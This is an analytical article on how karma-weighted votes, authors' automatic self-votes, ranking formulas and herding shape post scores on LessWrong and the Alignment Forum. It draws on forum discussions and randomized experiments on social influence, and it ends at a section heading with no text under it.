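# Karma-weighted voting and herding on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

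## Karma, scores and visibility on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009. The AI Alignment Forum, opened in 2018, is a smaller companion site for research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act according to human values. On both sites, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes of well-received, long-standing members count for more than those of newcomers. The resulting scores affect what other people read. A recurring worry is that this system reinforces itself, giving authors who are already known more attention than their writing alone would earn.

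Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit, runs both sites, which share a codebase, a database and user accounts. Alignment Forum posts and comments automatically appear on LessWrong, but not vice versa. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) put the Forum's membership at 50 to 100 people, from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Members could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Submissions from non-members appeared on LessWrong immediately, and administrators decided within three days whether to admit them to the Forum, partly based on how LessWrong users responded.

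Scores matter to people who write about alignment because much of the field's work never appears in a journal, or appears there late. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some researchers publish their findings first or mainly on LessWrong. The forum's builders listed "distributed rating of quality", by which they meant peer review, among the advantages of a forum over journals and conferences. On that view, scores partly serve the purpose of refereeing. *An alignment journal coming soon*, which announces a planned peer-reviewed venue, objects that forums are quick but do not certify quality, and that attention on them can follow trends and hype.

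The sites' influence is harder to measure. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, called them the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas. Rose is not a neutral source, since he had worked on grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, which quoted him in a fundraising appeal in December 2025. His team's 2023 survey offers some support for his claim. Open Philanthropy invited people whose work on global catastrophic risks it thought promising, and about 350 responded. About 40 of them listed LessWrong, not counting Yudkowsky's own writing, among the four things that had most helped them enter the work or get better at it.

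### Karma, scores and readers

A user's karma is the total number of points that votes have given to their posts and comments. The score of a single post or comment is the sum of the votes on it, each multiplied by the voter's weight. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a normal vote is a single click worth 1 or 2 points, and a strong vote is a longer press or a double tap worth 1 to 16 points depending on the voter's karma. So a score of 20 could come from twenty newcomers who each cast a normal vote, or from two users with 25,000 karma who each cast a strong vote. Hovering over a score shows how many people voted, and hovering over a username shows that user's karma.

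In *LessWrong FAQ*, Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, explains that votes are weighted so that people who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new sign-ups. The FAQ advises users to upvote what they want to see more of, and to judge the particular post or comment, not the person who wrote it. Comments also have a separate agreement vote for whether the reader thinks the comment is right.

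The Alignment Forum has its own karma score, marked with an omega, which counts only votes by people who can vote there. When one of them votes on a cross-posted piece on LessWrong, both scores change. LessWrong shows both scores, while the Alignment Forum shows only its own.

The LessWrong team has at times treated karma as a measure of the site's whole output. *[Team Update] Why we spent Q3 optimizing for karma* describes a quarter in which the team's target was the karma that users gave out. The team excluded its own votes, counted downvotes four times over, and raised the total for each post or comment to the power of 1.2. Under that formula, one post with a score of 100 counts for 251.2, while four posts with scores of 25 count for 190.4 in total. The team thought the single post probably was worth more than the four, which is reasonable if the extra 75 points reflect a better post but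 much less so if they reflect a post that more people happened to see.

A higher score brings a post more readers. LessWrong sorts its list of latest posts by recency and score, so a high-scoring post stays near the top for longer. Readers also filter what they see. The LessWrong user TurnTrout (2026), in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, complained that the site shows people scores before they have read anything. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, replied that he reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past and needs some way to choose. According to another reply in that thread, the site by default drops a post even from its full listing once its score reaches −5.

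Suppose, hypothetically, that one reader in twenty votes on a post and the average vote adds 1.5 points. A post that 400 people open would score 30, and one that 1,000 people open would score 75, even if both sets of readers were equally pleased. The second post may have had more readers because a few early votes kept it on the front page for another day. Competition for front-page places has also grown. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that visitors nearly doubled in 2025 and new submissions more than tripled, though much of the submitted text was machine-written and broke the site's rules.

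### Three routes to an advantage

An established author here means one who already has high karma or a known name on the site when a post goes up. Such an author might benefit from vote weights, herding on early votes, or moderators' choices. People often treat these as one effect, but testing each requires different evidence.

Weighting is the route most easily misread. It gives power to established *voters*, and nothing in the arithmetic refers to who wrote the post. Take a post with n votes, where each vote has a weight w and a direction v, which is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. Its score is the sum of w × v over all the votes, and that sum can be rewritten as

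score = n × (average w × average v + covariance of w and v).

The covariance is positive when voters with more weight like the post better than voters with less weight do, and zero when weight and opinion are unrelated. So the weights can raise established authors' scores relative to everyone else's in two ways. High-karma users may like established authors' posts better than other users do, which raises the covariance. Or high-karma users may vote on those posts more often, which raises the average weight. The second effect requires no difference of opinion, since ten normal upvotes from users with over 1,000 karma make a score of 20, while ten from newcomers make 10.

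Karma weighting moves scores towards the taste of established users, whatever that taste is. If high-karma users favoured unknown newcomers, the weighting would help those newcomers. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where votes also carry unequal weight, raises the concern that a fairly small group can influence which threads get seen. This concern about concentrated power could be justified even if established authors gained nothing.

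Herding means voting differently because of the votes already visible. For example, a reader who would not otherwise have voted on a comment upvotes it on seeing a score of +35, or downvotes it on seeing −4. This differs from the effect of exposure in the example above, where every reader voted as they would have done alone. On a live site the two usually work together, since herding raises the score and the higher score brings in more readers. TurnTrout calls the compound effect "rich get richer". It would favour established authors if their posts collected upvotes sooner than other people's. That could plausibly happen because LessWrong lets users subscribe to particular authors, so a known writer's first readers may well be more likely to be fans than a newcomer's.

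Moderators can give a post an audience without votes. They curate some posts, mark them with a star and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Any Alignment Forum member can also promote a LessWrong post to that forum, so a newcomer with a good post needs a moderator or member to notice it. Membership depends on reputation among existing members. According to the 2021 FAQ, even people who work on alignment professionally may not qualify until several members are excited to see their work.

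In each case, the advantage depends on whether voters or moderators read a known author's writing first or judge it more kindly. By default, the username appears in bold at the start of every comment, before the score and the text, though readers can choose to hide usernames until they hover over them. One participant in TurnTrout's thread thought the username was perhaps the most important signal of quality on the page.

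### Reputation and quality

Authors with more karma very probably get higher scores, but that would not prove favouritism. Karma is the sum of an author's past scores, so it is almost certain to correlate with the score of their next post if the quality of their writing is at all steady.

The problem can be put in one line. Suppose a post's score equals a × reputation + b × quality, plus luck. Anyone who compares scores with reputation alone, because nobody has measured quality separately, will find a slope of

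a + b × (covariance of reputation and quality ÷ variance of reputation).

The second term is positive whenever better writers have better reputations. The slope can therefore be steep even when a is zero, meaning that an author's name has no effect on the score. It can even be positive when a is negative, meaning that readers are harder on famous authors. Controlling for quality doesn't solve the problem, because the usual measure of a post's quality on these sites is its score, which may itself reflect the author's reputation. Karma also rises with the number of posts an author writes. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a 2022 survey of the field's literature, found a long-tailed distribution of articles per researcher, with a few people writing a great many. Some of them will have high karma mostly because they post a lot.

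The sites' own operators have relied on this kind of comparison. In November 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure hosted Inkhaven, a residency in which 41 writers each published a blog post every day. Residents wrote roughly 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's, and took 11 of the top 20 places. Habryka offered these figures as evidence for his guess that the residents' posts were of higher average quality. He may be right, but the residents spent a month together at a venue that belongs to the people who run the site, and some presumably arrived with readers of their own. The same gap would appear if residents read and upvoted their friends' posts, or if their existing readers upvoted them.

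Another commenter in TurnTrout's thread argued that it is rational to expect a writer with a record of being right to be right again. A reply agreed, but pointed out that a reader who upvotes because they trust the author adds no information, and that the next reader will mistake the vote for an independent opinion. Readers can therefore sensibly use an author's name to decide what to read, but it is a poor reason to vote.

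One way to separate the effect of early votes from the quality of posts is to give randomly chosen posts an early upvote and compare their final scores with those of posts that didn't get one. Because the posts were chosen at random, the two groups should be equally good on average, so any lasting gap comes from herding or exposure. An experimenter would learn little about established authors in particular without also checking whether the extra vote helps them more than it helps others.

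A second method is to show people the same work with and without the author's name. Because the text is identical, a difference in the ratings measures the effect of the author's reputation. The same method could test whether moderators favour well-known authors when they curate posts. Curated posts often come from well-known authors, but that may be because those authors wrote the best posts. If moderators chose differently with the names removed, that would be evidence of favouritism.

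The most direct way to measure the effect of vote weights is to recount past votes with each one worth a single point. If the ranking of posts barely changes, the weights have little effect, but if established authors' posts drop, the weights had been helping them. A recount requires the record of who cast which vote, and readers can see only the total score and the number of voters. It also somewhat understates the effect because it holds the votes fixed. Under equal weights, some posts would have left the front page sooner and missed some of the votes they received.

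## How votes are weighted by the voter's karma

LessWrong converts a user's karma into vote weight with a fixed table. A new account's strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 point, the same as its normal vote. The weight of a normal vote changes only once, at 1,000 karma. Downvotes subtract points at the same rates.

| Karma of at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
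| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The rules are in the site's open-source code, which the Effective Altruism Forum also uses. A commenter on that forum's post *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* compared an older description of the weights with the code. The one difference they found was that normal votes no longer rise to 3 points.

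Few users get near the top of the table. The developer who wrote the scale once guessed that strong votes went up to about 10 points and that perhaps two or three people were at that level. Another user looked at the code and said Yudkowsky's were worth 13. The developer admitted underestimating how unevenly karma is spread, and couldn't remember why the steps between 11 and 13 points are closer together than the others.

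### From one size of vote to two

Before LessWrong introduced strong votes in 2018, every vote counted at the voter's full weight. A member of the site's team explained that this made some downvotes too strong for mild disapproval. When a newcomer's comment was slightly off, the team member wanted to lower it from 1 point to 0, which feels like an awkward silence. But a downvote from a user with a weight of 6 lowered it to −5, the level at which a comment should be hidden. Upvotes had a related problem, because people use them both for comments they were glad to see and for comments they think everyone should read.

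The team decided to offer two sizes of vote and tested them on a development copy of the site. Normal votes were worth 1 to 3 points and strong votes 1 to 15. The developers considered a curve on which each extra point would require five times as much karma as the last, but found it too coarse, and gentler curves gave awkward numbers. So they picked numbers that felt right. These roughly follow a log2 curve, so each doubling of karma adds about one point.

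The team also considered letting people give any number of points up to their maximum, but thought people would have to make too fine a decision at every vote. They disagreed about how much normal votes should count. One member leaned towards making them worth 1 point for everybody, while Habryka wanted people who had been around long enough to understand the site's culture to have a bigger say even in normal votes. In February 2020 the team dropped the 3-point level, which had begun at 25,000 karma, and kept the 2-point level.

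### What more karma buys

Between 100 and 50,000 karma, each threshold is 2 or 2.5 times the one before. Over the longer stretch from 100 to 500,000, a strong vote gains 13 points in a little over 12 doublings. At the thresholds above 100, the table is within about a point of

strong vote weight = log₂(karma) − 4.

The shape of this curve matters because votes add to a user's karma, and more karma makes that user's votes heavier. Suppose everyone in a group of users with 1,000 karma each receives 100 strong upvotes a year from others in the group. At 6 points a vote, each user gains 600 karma, or 60%. In a second group, where everyone has 100,000 karma, each strong upvote adds 13 points, so 100 of them add 1,300 karma, or 1.3%. The second group starts the year with 100 times as much karma per person as the first and ends it with about 63 times as much.

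If vote weight were proportional to karma instead, both groups' karma would grow by 60%, and the second group would continue to have 100 times as much as the first for as long as the voting went on. In general, if a user receives n votes a year from people with similar karma K and vote weight w(K), K grows at a rate of n × w(K) a year. A proportional weight makes that growth exponential. A logarithmic weight makes it only slightly faster than linear, so the feedback from karma to weight is heavily damped. The higher-karma group's lead in points still grows, by 700 in this example.

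Damping slows the growth of inequality at the top, but the scale is steep at the bottom. A user's strong vote rises from 1 point to 6 over the first 1,000 karma, then to 13 over the next 99,000, so the largest proportional gap is between a newcomer and a moderately active user. One participant in the 2018 test was surprised to have a weight of 5 after only a few months on the site. The team replied that it wanted good writers to reach the middle of the range fairly easily and still have room to grow. It argued that a scale that stopped at 5 would leave little difference between a user with 2,000 karma and one with 200,000.

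Normal votes differ by at most a factor of two, so how unequal votes are in practice depends on how often people use strong votes. One user who reviewed six weeks of voting estimated that strong votes made up at most 1 or 2% of votes on comments and between 5 and 25% of votes on posts. At those rates, a voter with 10,000 karma would give posts an average of 2.35 to 3.75 points per vote, compared with 1 for a newcomer. Other users reported using strong votes more sparingly as their weight grew. One with a 10-point strong vote rarely used it on comments, because most comments score between 0 and 10 and a single such vote would outweigh everyone else's.

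These reports come from a few volunteers, and people who strong-vote everything are probably less likely to announce it. The first user did, however, often cast strong votes in arguments about community norms. The weights at the top of the table may therefore matter most in disputes over how the site should run.

### The author's own vote

LessWrong automatically upvotes new posts and comments on the author's behalf. This is a strong vote by default for posts and now a normal vote for comments. An author with 10,000 karma therefore starts a post at 9 points and a comment at 2, while a newcomer starts both at 1.

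In 2018, authors' automatic votes on their own comments were strong votes too. One user objected that when the author's vote is strong and everyone else's is normal, a typical comment's score mostly reflects who wrote it, since most comments get few votes. A comment by an author with 10,000 karma would have started with the same score as a newcomer's comment that four experienced readers had upvoted. LessWrong shows the highest-scoring comments first by default, so these starting scores would also have affected which comments people read.

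Some authors reduced the automatic vote themselves, but another user noted that readers might take the lower score as a sign that somebody had downvoted the comment. The later change of default deals with most of this problem, since a 1-point difference between an established commenter and a newcomer will decide little besides ties.

The head start remains on posts, though each further upvote makes it a smaller part of the total. Suppose ten readers each give both posts a normal upvote worth 2 points. The established author's post then has 29 points and the newcomer's has 21. After fifty such upvotes, the scores are 109 and 101. The gap is still 8 points, but the established author's score has gone from nine times the newcomer's to about 8% higher.

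### How long a head start lasts

According to *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, the site has sorted its front page since its 2017–18 relaunch with a formula taken from Hacker News, a technology news site:

ranking value = score ÷ (age + b)^a.

Here b is a small allowance that stops new posts from ranking at the top immediately, and a sets how quickly a post sinks as it ages. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives the original version, in which b is 2 hours and a is 1.8. Hacker News first subtracts one vote from the total, which cancels the submitter's own vote. LessWrong's formula does not subtract a vote, so an author's automatic vote counts towards the post's position at full weight.

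A post leaves the front page when its ranking value falls below that of the last post on the list. If that cut-off is L, a post with score S reaches it at the age

t = (S ÷ L)^(1/a) − b.

The table below compares the newcomer's post with the one by an author who has 10,000 karma. It uses the Hacker News constants and a cut-off at which a post with 21 points lasts exactly 24 hours.

| Votes from readers (2 points each) | Newcomer's post | Established author's post | Extra time |
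|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point, 2.8 hours | 9 points, 14.2 hours | 11.4 hours |
| Ten | 21 points, 24 hours | 29 points, 29.1 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Fifty | 101 points, 60.2 hours | 109 points, 62.9 hours | 2.7 hours |

A smaller exponent a would make the effect last longer. At 1.2, the extra time is still about 8 hours after ten votes and 6 hours after fifty. With either exponent, though, the head start matters far more for a post with few votes than for one that is already popular.

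The calculation assumes that each post has its final score from the beginning and faces steady competition from other posts. Real posts collect votes gradually, and nearly all of them pass through the first row of the table. A newcomer's post published late in the evening might drop off the page before anyone votes, while the established author's post is still there in the morning, and its extra readers may add votes. So an 8-point lead could matter more than the table suggests. But if one user with 10,000 karma strong-upvotes the newcomer's post, it goes from 1 point to 10 and overtakes the other.

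A post's position also depends on its topic. Readers can raise or lower whole topics, and by default the site boosts posts about rationality and about understanding the world. The team introduced those boosts when posts about AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else. An alignment post may therefore need a higher score than a post on a favoured topic to appear in the same position.

A post's ranking also depends on when the site starts counting its age. Until moderators decide whether a post belongs on the front page, it is visible mainly to readers who have opted in to see everything. If the site counted age from that decision, a slow decision would help the author, because the post would reach the front page with votes already on it. Counting from publication would make the delay harmful, since the post would spend part of it at the age when it would otherwise rank highest.

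The formula now decides only part of what logged-in readers see. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* describes a new default list that takes half its posts from the old ranking and half from a commercial recommendation service, which learns from what people click on, read to the end and vote on. In an early test, the service raised the click rate by 20 to 30%, mostly by showing people the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. The team then required half of the service's recommendations to be more than a year old and another 30% to be more than a month old. An author's automatic vote can do little for posts recommended by the service, because most of them are well past their first day.

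### Voters who aim for a score

Many readers apparently take a post's current score into account when they vote, which the example so far has ignored. Based on interviews with users, a member of the LessWrong team guessed that between 30 and 60% of them think a post has a right score and vote to move it towards that score.

Wei Dai, a longstanding contributor to the site, was one of them and gave two reasons. A vote takes the same effort whatever the current score is, but matters less when the score is already high. Dai also wanted to counter the rich-get-richer effect, which can distort scores through exposure even if everyone votes independently.

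If enough people vote this way, the automatic vote stops affecting the final score. Suppose readers broadly agree that a post deserves 40 points. The established author's post needs 31 more and the newcomer's needs 39, but both finish at about 40. The high starting score discourages later upvotes, which is the opposite of the herding that people usually worry about. Another user complained that high-karma authors would get less encouragement from other people because their own vote had already supplied part of the total.

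Said Achmiz, who runs GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site, thought that voting to bring a post to a target score defeated the purpose of voting, because votes are supposed to add up readers' opinions and would no longer express them. This approach also requires each voter to guess how many other people are reading and how they will vote. If several readers see a post at 35 points and all decide to lift it to 40, it will end up above 40.

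A team member defended taking a comment's current score into account when voting, using a thought experiment in which 100 copies of the same reader see one good comment and one excellent one. If they all upvote whatever they like, the two comments get the same score. If they stop upvoting the good one at about 35, the excellent one ends up with a higher score. Upvoting the good comment at random about a third of the time would have the same effect. If a score overshot, people could return and change their votes.

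Achmiz preferred the random method, since it doesn't depend on what anyone else is doing. His argument is stronger on this point because corrections depend on people returning to a discussion they have finished with, and I think any reader of old threads would agree.

The team member's estimate still matters for the head start, since it suggests that a good share of voters partly cancel it.

### Why LessWrong weights votes

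The developers' main reason for unequal votes was to protect the site from sudden floods of new users. On Reddit, the most upvoted items on a topic board often have little to do with its subject, because items that reach Reddit's front page draw votes from people who have never visited the board. The developer who wrote LessWrong's scale argued that weighting makes scores steadier and easier to compare, and considered it the most helpful feature they had worked on there, though still messy.

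If 100 newcomers upvote a post, they add 100 points. Cancelling that would take 100 people if all votes were equal. Under karma weighting, it takes 50 users with over 1,000 karma casting normal votes, or 12 users with 10,000 karma casting strong votes, which are worth 108 points in total. Weighting therefore gives limited protection against newcomers' votes unless established users cast strong votes, which the team hoped they would do sparingly.

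The other argument was about trust, as the team wanted the people who had contributed most to the site's ideas to have strong votes of 10 to 15 points. One team member, whose own vote was worth 5 to 8 points, thought this was fair: "I'm only working on building the site, I didn't invent a new decision theory." That member was also glad that a newer user whose posts moderators had curated could have more influence than others who had been around for as long.

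The team also didn't want authors to try to attract as many readers as possible, because it expected this to favor catchy, tribal or merely inoffensive writing, as on much of the internet. People often upvote things they like without considering whether the argument is good, and if all votes have equal weight, those upvotes count as much as careful judgements.

This last argument also assumes that users with high karma vote more carefully. They may well know the site's standards better, but karma measures how other people received their writing, and someone who writes well can still vote carelessly or vote for friends. The case for weighting as a defence against floods of new users is stronger, because it assumes only that established users know the site better than newcomers do.

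### Objections to strong votes

The software doesn't limit how many strong votes a user can cast. In the 2018 announcement, the team acknowledged this and relied on users' good faith, along with the minor inconvenience of holding down a button, to discourage overuse. A critic replied that this gives more control over the discussion to inconsiderate users, who ignore the unwritten limit that considerate users observe. The critic thought the team should have changed the incentives so that no one had to work out how much strong voting was too much.

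One participant wanted strong votes to lose power the more a person used them. Others suggested asking for a short private message with each strong vote. The team liked the second idea but preferred to try the simpler system first. It ruled out punishing people for how they voted, since an inquiry would mean discussing their votes in public. People who expected to have to justify their votes might also stop voting independently. The site does ban voting from fake accounts and mass voting on a person's work, and moderators occasionally inspect voting records when they suspect either.

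In a later discussion, another user argued that anyone who suspects others of using strong votes freely has a reason to do the same, much as voters who can score candidates from 0 to 10 have a reason to give only 0s and 10s. This user had avoided strong votes as an unfair exaggeration of their voice, but expected that scruple to disappear once enough other people seemed to have dropped it. Someone answered that the community had granted the extra weight through its votes, and that there was nothing wrong with using it as intended. That is a fair defense of a single strong vote, but it doesn't address what would stop strong voting from escalating. The self-reports of sparing use suggest that it hadn't escalated far among the people who answered, at least outside controversies.

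Heavy votes can also reveal who cast them. If two people are arguing in a quiet thread and a comment drops by 9 points, its author can make a good guess at who did it. One user found this more awkward than fully public voting, because both people suspect what happened and neither can be sure that the other knows. The same user said that having a large vote felt like a disadvantage because they were reluctant to use it, and proposed a cap of about 5 points. A team member hadn't noticed being able to identify voters in the first two weeks. The team considered attaching names to strong votes, making all votes public, or adding a few random points to each score. Calls for a flatter scale have continued, especially on the Effective Altruism Forum.

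Other participants found that scores had become harder to interpret. One used to assume that a score of 100 meant 20 to 50 people liked a post, and now thought it might mean as few as 10. Another worried that once most readers have left an old discussion, a single user with a weight of 9 can strong-upvote one comment and strong-downvote another, changing the gap between them by 18 points. The proposed remedy was to freeze the scores on posts from the older version of the site, where people had voted under different rules. Readers can now check how many people voted, which addresses much of the first complaint.

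### The Alignment Forum's second score

The Alignment Forum adds another layer of weighting by keeping a separate tally. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, which introduced a closed test of the site in July 2018, said this tally would better represent what technical researchers thought. Some non-members can also vote in it. During the test, an administrator could mark a LessWrong user's comment as belonging on the Forum, which let that user vote there but not necessarily post. By the public launch that October, the developers said, a single promotion by any member was enough to give the author a vote.

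Several hundred researchers had contributed to the Forum by 2021, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, so the people who can vote there probably outnumber full members several times over. They are still a small group compared with LessWrong's users.

A vote's weight in a post's Alignment Forum score depends on the voter's Alignment Forum karma. If the thresholds are the same as on LessWrong, a strong upvote from a researcher with 10,000 LessWrong karma and 100 Alignment Forum karma adds 9 points to the post's LessWrong score and 3 to its Alignment Forum score. A strong upvote from a popular LessWrong writer with 50,000 karma who has never had anything promoted to the Alignment Forum adds 11 points to the LessWrong score and none to the Alignment Forum score.

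According to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), a user's main karma total combines points from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so a researcher who earns karma with alignment posts gets a heavier vote on everything on LessWrong. But karma earned on LessWrong by writing about productivity or history adds no weight to a user's votes on the Forum.

An outsider's success on LessWrong therefore doesn't carry over to the Alignment Forum. A newcomer's alignment post might reach 60 points on LessWrong with votes from 30 people, only two of whom can vote on the Forum. If a member promotes the post and those two gave it normal upvotes, readers' votes give it a Forum score between 2 and 4, and Forum visitors see only that score. An established researcher's post may also have a head start on the Forum, if the author's automatic vote counts in both tallies as other votes do. For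 an author with 1,000 Alignment Forum karma, that vote would add 6 points, more than the newcomer's post received from its readers. Because fewer people vote on the Forum, this head start would take longer to fade there than on LessWrong.

The separation can also help an outsider. A technical post that most LessWrong readers skip can do well on the Forum among the few people able to judge it, and the wider LessWrong readership can't vote it down there. Promotion then gives the author a vote and a chance to earn more weight. But promotion depends on being noticed, and an outsider's comments may be harder to notice than a member's. During the 2018 test, comments by non-members stayed on LessWrong unless an administrator moved them to the Forum, and researchers asked the team to make those comments easier to find.

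In the comments on *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, one LessWrong user complained of "even more explicit status stratification" and asked the team to at least hide the omega scores from people who couldn't earn them. Another imagined a site where readers could choose which group's votes to count, with the Alignment Forum as one of the groups. Readers could then have seen how a post ranked among newcomers, or among people outside the field, as easily as among researchers.

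## The 2013 experiment with random votes on a news site's comments

A large experiment on another website directly measured the effect one early vote can have. In *Social Influence Bias*, published in *Science* in August 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested random votes on a social news site where members discuss stories and vote each other's comments up or down. According to MIT News, the researchers couldn't name the site for legal reasons, but Aral said it was similar to Reddit.

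The study covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 of them to receive one upvote when they appeared and about 2,000 to receive one downvote, and left the rest alone as a control group. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups came from the added vote.

The first person to view an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to view an untreated one. The upvoted comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

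These are relative increases, and the absolute change for any one reader may be small. If 5 in 100 first viewers would have upvoted an untreated comment, a 32% increase would raise that to 6.6 in 100. The effect builds up because later readers see each extra upvote. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, quotes the researchers' finding that readers didn't downvote the inflated comments any more often than the others, so extra downvotes didn't offset the inflation.

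Comments that started with a random downvote, unlike those that started with a random upvote, finished with about the same average rating as the control group. They attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes, apparently from readers who thought the low score was unfair, and the two reactions cancelled out. The average may hide differences between comments. If some readers correct a low score and others add to it, one comment can recover fully while another keeps falling.

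### Changed opinions and extra voters

Readers of the site could upvote a comment, downvote it or do nothing, so a random upvote could raise the final score by changing what readers thought of the comment, leading more of them to vote, or changing which kinds of readers voted.

Suppose 1,000 people view a comment, and 40 upvote it and 10 downvote it, for a score of 30. If an early upvote draws attention to the comment and 25 more people vote, split in the same proportion, there will be 60 upvotes and 15 downvotes. The score rises to 45, but the share of upvotes stays at 80%. If instead the same 50 people vote but five of them switch from down to up, the score rises to 40 and the share of upvotes to 90%.

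The researchers could distinguish changes in who voted from changes in opinion because they saw the same users vote many times. In the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor explains that they divided users into groups and checked whether the treatments changed which groups voted, for example by attracting people who upvote nearly everything. They found little evidence of that, but the share of upvotes within groups did change. Taylor concluded that changed opinion was at least one significant part of the effect, and mentioned that the paper's reviewers had pressed the team hard on this question.

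Both treatments also increased the number of people voting. Members of this site usually voted up, so higher turnout alone would have raised scores. This helps explain why the random downvotes had so little lasting effect on scores.

Extra turnout still counts as herding in the sense used here, since those readers voted because of a vote they had seen. But it affects how much a reader can infer from a high score. In the first example above, the comment's score rose by half even though readers liked it no more than before.

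### Topics, friends and the habit of voting up

The size of the effect depended on the subject. Upvotes led to further upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society. The researchers detected no herding on stories about economics or IT, or on those filed under "fun" or "general news". Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether the difference came from how subjective a topic is or from how emotional people get about it.

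It isn't obvious which of the experiment's topics AI alignment most resembles. A thread about a proof or a training method may be like the IT stories, while one about whether an AI company can be trusted is probably closer to politics. If so, herding on LessWrong would be strongest in disputes about organisations and community norms, but this is a guess. Splitting the treated comments by topic also leaves fewer in each category, so the experiment could more easily have missed a real effect in any one of them.

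Herding also varied with whether readers were reading the opinions of friends or enemies. Duncan Watts, a sociologist then at Microsoft Research who had run earlier experiments on social influence, described friends as "stepping in to correct" the negative votes. This is the closest the study comes to showing an effect of who the author is. Authors with many friends on the site presumably had more people ready to counter early negative votes than newcomers did. LessWrong's established authors may get a similar advantage from their subscribers.

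Watts also questioned how far the asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes would generalise. He thought it would make more sense if people on this site tended to be positive, and he asked whether that tendency was peculiar to the site or common in online feedback. When nearly every vote is an upvote, a comment at −1 looks like a probable mistake, and a sympathetic reader can correct it with one click. Readers are less likely to do so on a site where people downvote freely, because −1 looks normal there. A later experiment on Reddit found that random downvotes did lower final scores, which suggests that the asymmetry does not hold on every site.

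### What carries over to LessWrong

A single vote by a stranger changed how people voted on an ordinary discussion site. The same probably happens on LessWrong, which also shows readers the score before they vote. Participants in the site's 2026 argument over when to show scores have cited the experiment for this reason. The readers in 2013 were a different group with different habits, and LessWrong users know more than most people about cognitive biases, though knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily protect anyone from it.

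The news site didn't sort comments by score. *Meta* points out that this reduced one source of bias in the experiment, because an upvoted comment didn't move up the page and gain readers that way. The 25% increase therefore mostly reflects herding rather than greater exposure. LessWrong puts high-scoring comments first by default, so an early upvote there could also bring more readers, and the combined effect could be larger than 25%.

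Sorting may also make readers less likely to correct a downvoted comment's score, because fewer of them see the comment. On the news site, one downvote took a comment to −1, where it stayed in view. On LessWrong, one strong downvote from a user with 10,000 karma takes a newcomer's comment from 1 point to −8, well below the level at which the site's developers thought a comment should be hidden.

### A first vote worth 9 points

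Every vote on the news site counted for one point, and the researchers added only one vote to each treated comment. On LessWrong, an author with 10,000 karma starts a post at 9 points by default. The experiment provides no basis for predicting the effect of a head start that large.

If each of the nine points added 25% of the score the post would otherwise have received, the post would finish at 3.25 times that score. If the increases compounded, it would finish at about 7.5 times that score. If readers only notice whether a score is above zero, it would finish at 1.25 times that score, the same as with a single point. The 2013 results fit all three possibilities because the researchers tested only one size of upvote.

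Experiments elsewhere suggest that increasing the size of a head start brings diminishing returns. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes a set of field experiments by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues. In one, they picked new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and gave them either nothing, 1% of their funding goal from one donor, or 4% from four separate donors. Among projects that got nothing, 32% went on to attract a donation from somebody else, compared with 74% of those given one early donor and 87% of those given four. The first donor added 42 percentage points, while the next three together added 13, which was not statistically significant. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since a group already at 74% can gain at most 26 points.

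*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up study, avoided that ceiling by counting signatures on petitions. The researchers posted 400 similar petitions about economic inequality on Change.org and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers. Even 59 was too few to get a petition onto the site's list of popular ones, so a bigger head start couldn't bring in extra readers through that list. Most later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, one of whom signed 321. When those people were excluded, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The researchers estimated that it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one additional signature.

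These results suggest that the first sign of approval matters most and that going from one to nine adds much less. But the petition experiment had no group that started with zero signatures, so it couldn't measure the effect of the first one. Signing a petition or giving money is also a different decision from upvoting a post, and neither experiment included a single person whose support counted nine times.

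The source of the points may matter more than their number. A reader of the news site who saw one upvote would take it as a stranger's approval. The 9 points on a new LessWrong post are the author's own vote, and a reader who hovers over the score can see that only one person has voted. Some readers will ignore the points for that reason, but others may treat them as evidence that the author is trusted on the site. In that case, any extra upvotes come from favour towards an established author as much as from herding.

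Some of the LessWrong users who vote towards a target score would also downvote a comment whose score was too high. In the comments on *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one of them said they might strong-downvote a new user's comment to bring it from 18 points to the 10 it seemed to deserve. Readers on the news site apparently didn't do this to comments that were one point too high, but they might have if the difference had been eight points.

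### Whether later votes wash out the first

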